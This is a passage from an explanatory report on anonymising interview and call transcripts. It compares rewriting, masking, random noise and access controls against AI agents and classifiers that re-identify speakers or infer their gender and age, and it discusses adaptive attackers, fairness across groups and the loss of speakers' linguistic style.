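*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) shows how much information useful to researchers can be lost when transcripts are anonymized. Li, Wen and Li took 53 interview transcripts whose speakers an AI agent with web search had identified, altered them in various ways, and had three such agents try again to identify the speakers. They also measured how much of the useful information remained.

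| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Research information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and other identifiers | 26–40 | 96% |
| Li and colleagues' rewriting method | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Random noise, *ε* = 10 per token | 0 | 0% |
| Random noise, *ε* = 140 per token | 4–10 | 59% |

An *ε* of 10 gives only a weak theoretical guarantee of privacy, yet using it removed everything the researchers wanted to keep. Rewriting carried no guarantee but gave a much better compromise between privacy and usefulness. As with the telephone calls, these figures measure only whether a speaker can be identified, and a speaker whom no agent can identify may still be recognisable as a man over 60.

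### Restricting access to the full transcript

Sometimes a transcript's wording must stay unchanged, for example when a linguist is counting "um" or a company is investigating a complaint. Whoever holds the transcript can then limit who sees it, how long it is kept and what people may do with it. These controls don't make a classifier less accurate, but they reduce the number of people who can run one on the transcript.

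An archive could let researchers analyse transcripts on its own computers and take away only the results. Someone must check those results first, because a table of each speaker's word counts would contain all the input that a program like Boulis and Ostendorf's uses to infer gender. Totals for a large group would reveal little about any member.

Deleting old transcripts limits the damage from a theft. A call centre that handles 10,000 calls a day holds 900,000 transcripts if it deletes them after 90 days, and about 18 million if it keeps them for five years. Deleting transcripts sooner also leaves fewer calls from each customer.

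Rules about how transcripts may be used work only if people obey them. A contract can forbid researchers to infer gender or age, and data protection law may already restrict such inferences, but neither will stop someone who has stolen the transcripts from making them.

Access controls have one clear advantage over publishing an altered transcript: the holder can tighten them later, whereas nobody can recall a published file when a better model appears. Li and colleagues therefore advise organisations to treat anonymisation as continuing risk management. They recommend telling participants about the remaining risk and testing transcripts against several models before release. They suggest using software only to mark risky passages, so that a person can decide what to change.

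### How should a defence be tested?

A classifier trained on ordinary transcripts may fail on altered ones simply because the wording is unfamiliar. Suppose a program always changes "my husband" to "my partner" and "my wife" to "my spouse". The original classifier loses its two best clues, but one trained on altered transcripts learns that "my partner" points to a woman and "my spouse" to a man. Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore test both a static attacker, which trains on original texts, and an adaptive attacker, which first alters its training texts in the same way.

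Testing a defence only against a program that hasn't been trained on rewritten text can greatly overstate its protection. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, had a language model describe each writer's typical sentence length, punctuation, vocabulary and tone, then rewrite the text to hide those habits. On reviews by nine people, a program's F1 score for identifying the author fell from 77% to 21%. Rewriting still protected the writers after the program was retrained on rewritten reviews, but the score rose to 35%, reversing a quarter of the drop.

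Aggazzotti and colleagues did not retrain their program, and they warn that an attacker with access to rewritten transcripts might do better. Their near-chance result is therefore a best case for rewriting as a defence. Shen and colleagues used a general-purpose model as the attacker. A harder test would give that model some rewritten texts with the correct labels.

A defence can also fail to protect some people even when it works well on average. Suppose that, after rewriting, a program infers gender with 55% accuracy for 900 speakers under 60 and 95% accuracy for 100 older speakers. Overall accuracy is only 59%, even though the older speakers have almost no protection. Researchers should report results for each gender and age group, and for people whose interests or speech are unusual for their group. Khan and colleagues leave fairness between users to future work.

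Tests of a defence need to measure an attacker's most confident guesses separately, because the attacker can ignore the doubtful ones. When Tsaprazlis and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B on matching speakers, the two models had nearly the same equal error rate. But at a threshold that wrongly accepted 1% of the pairs from different speakers, GPT-5-mini recognised 28% of the true matches and Llama-3.3-70B recognised 13%. Two defences that leave an attacker with the same average accuracy could likewise differ in how many confident, correct guesses they allow.

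### Does neutral wording erase how people talk?

Rewriting protects speakers by replacing their style with the model's, which is not neutral. In one of Khan and colleagues' examples, a blogger's "an interesting article on human stupidity" became "an intriguing piece about human behavior patterns", which loses both the joke and the blogger's opinion. People who say "innit" or "ain't" lose more of their style than people who already speak formally. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) links the spread of language models to more uniform writing in general, and rewriting whole archives would add to that.

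How much is lost by rewriting a transcript depends on why people need it. A company that counts complaints about late deliveries loses nothing if every customer sounds the same, but an oral history archive loses much of what it exists to preserve. A linguist who compared rewritten transcripts might wrongly conclude that teenagers and pensioners talk alike. Oral history and language research archives therefore have good reason to keep the original words and restrict access to them.

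Some speakers also want their gender or age to be clear. A woman describing sex discrimination at work can't make her point if the software hides that she is a woman. Shen and colleagues designed IntentAnony for such cases. It infers what the writer is trying to achieve and removes only the clues that don't serve that purpose, which may be why it preserved more of the meaning than the other methods. But the models' judgements of purpose overlapped with human ones by only 70% to 78%, so the software will sometimes delete what a speaker most wanted to say. Showing speakers the edited version before its release would let them restore those details.
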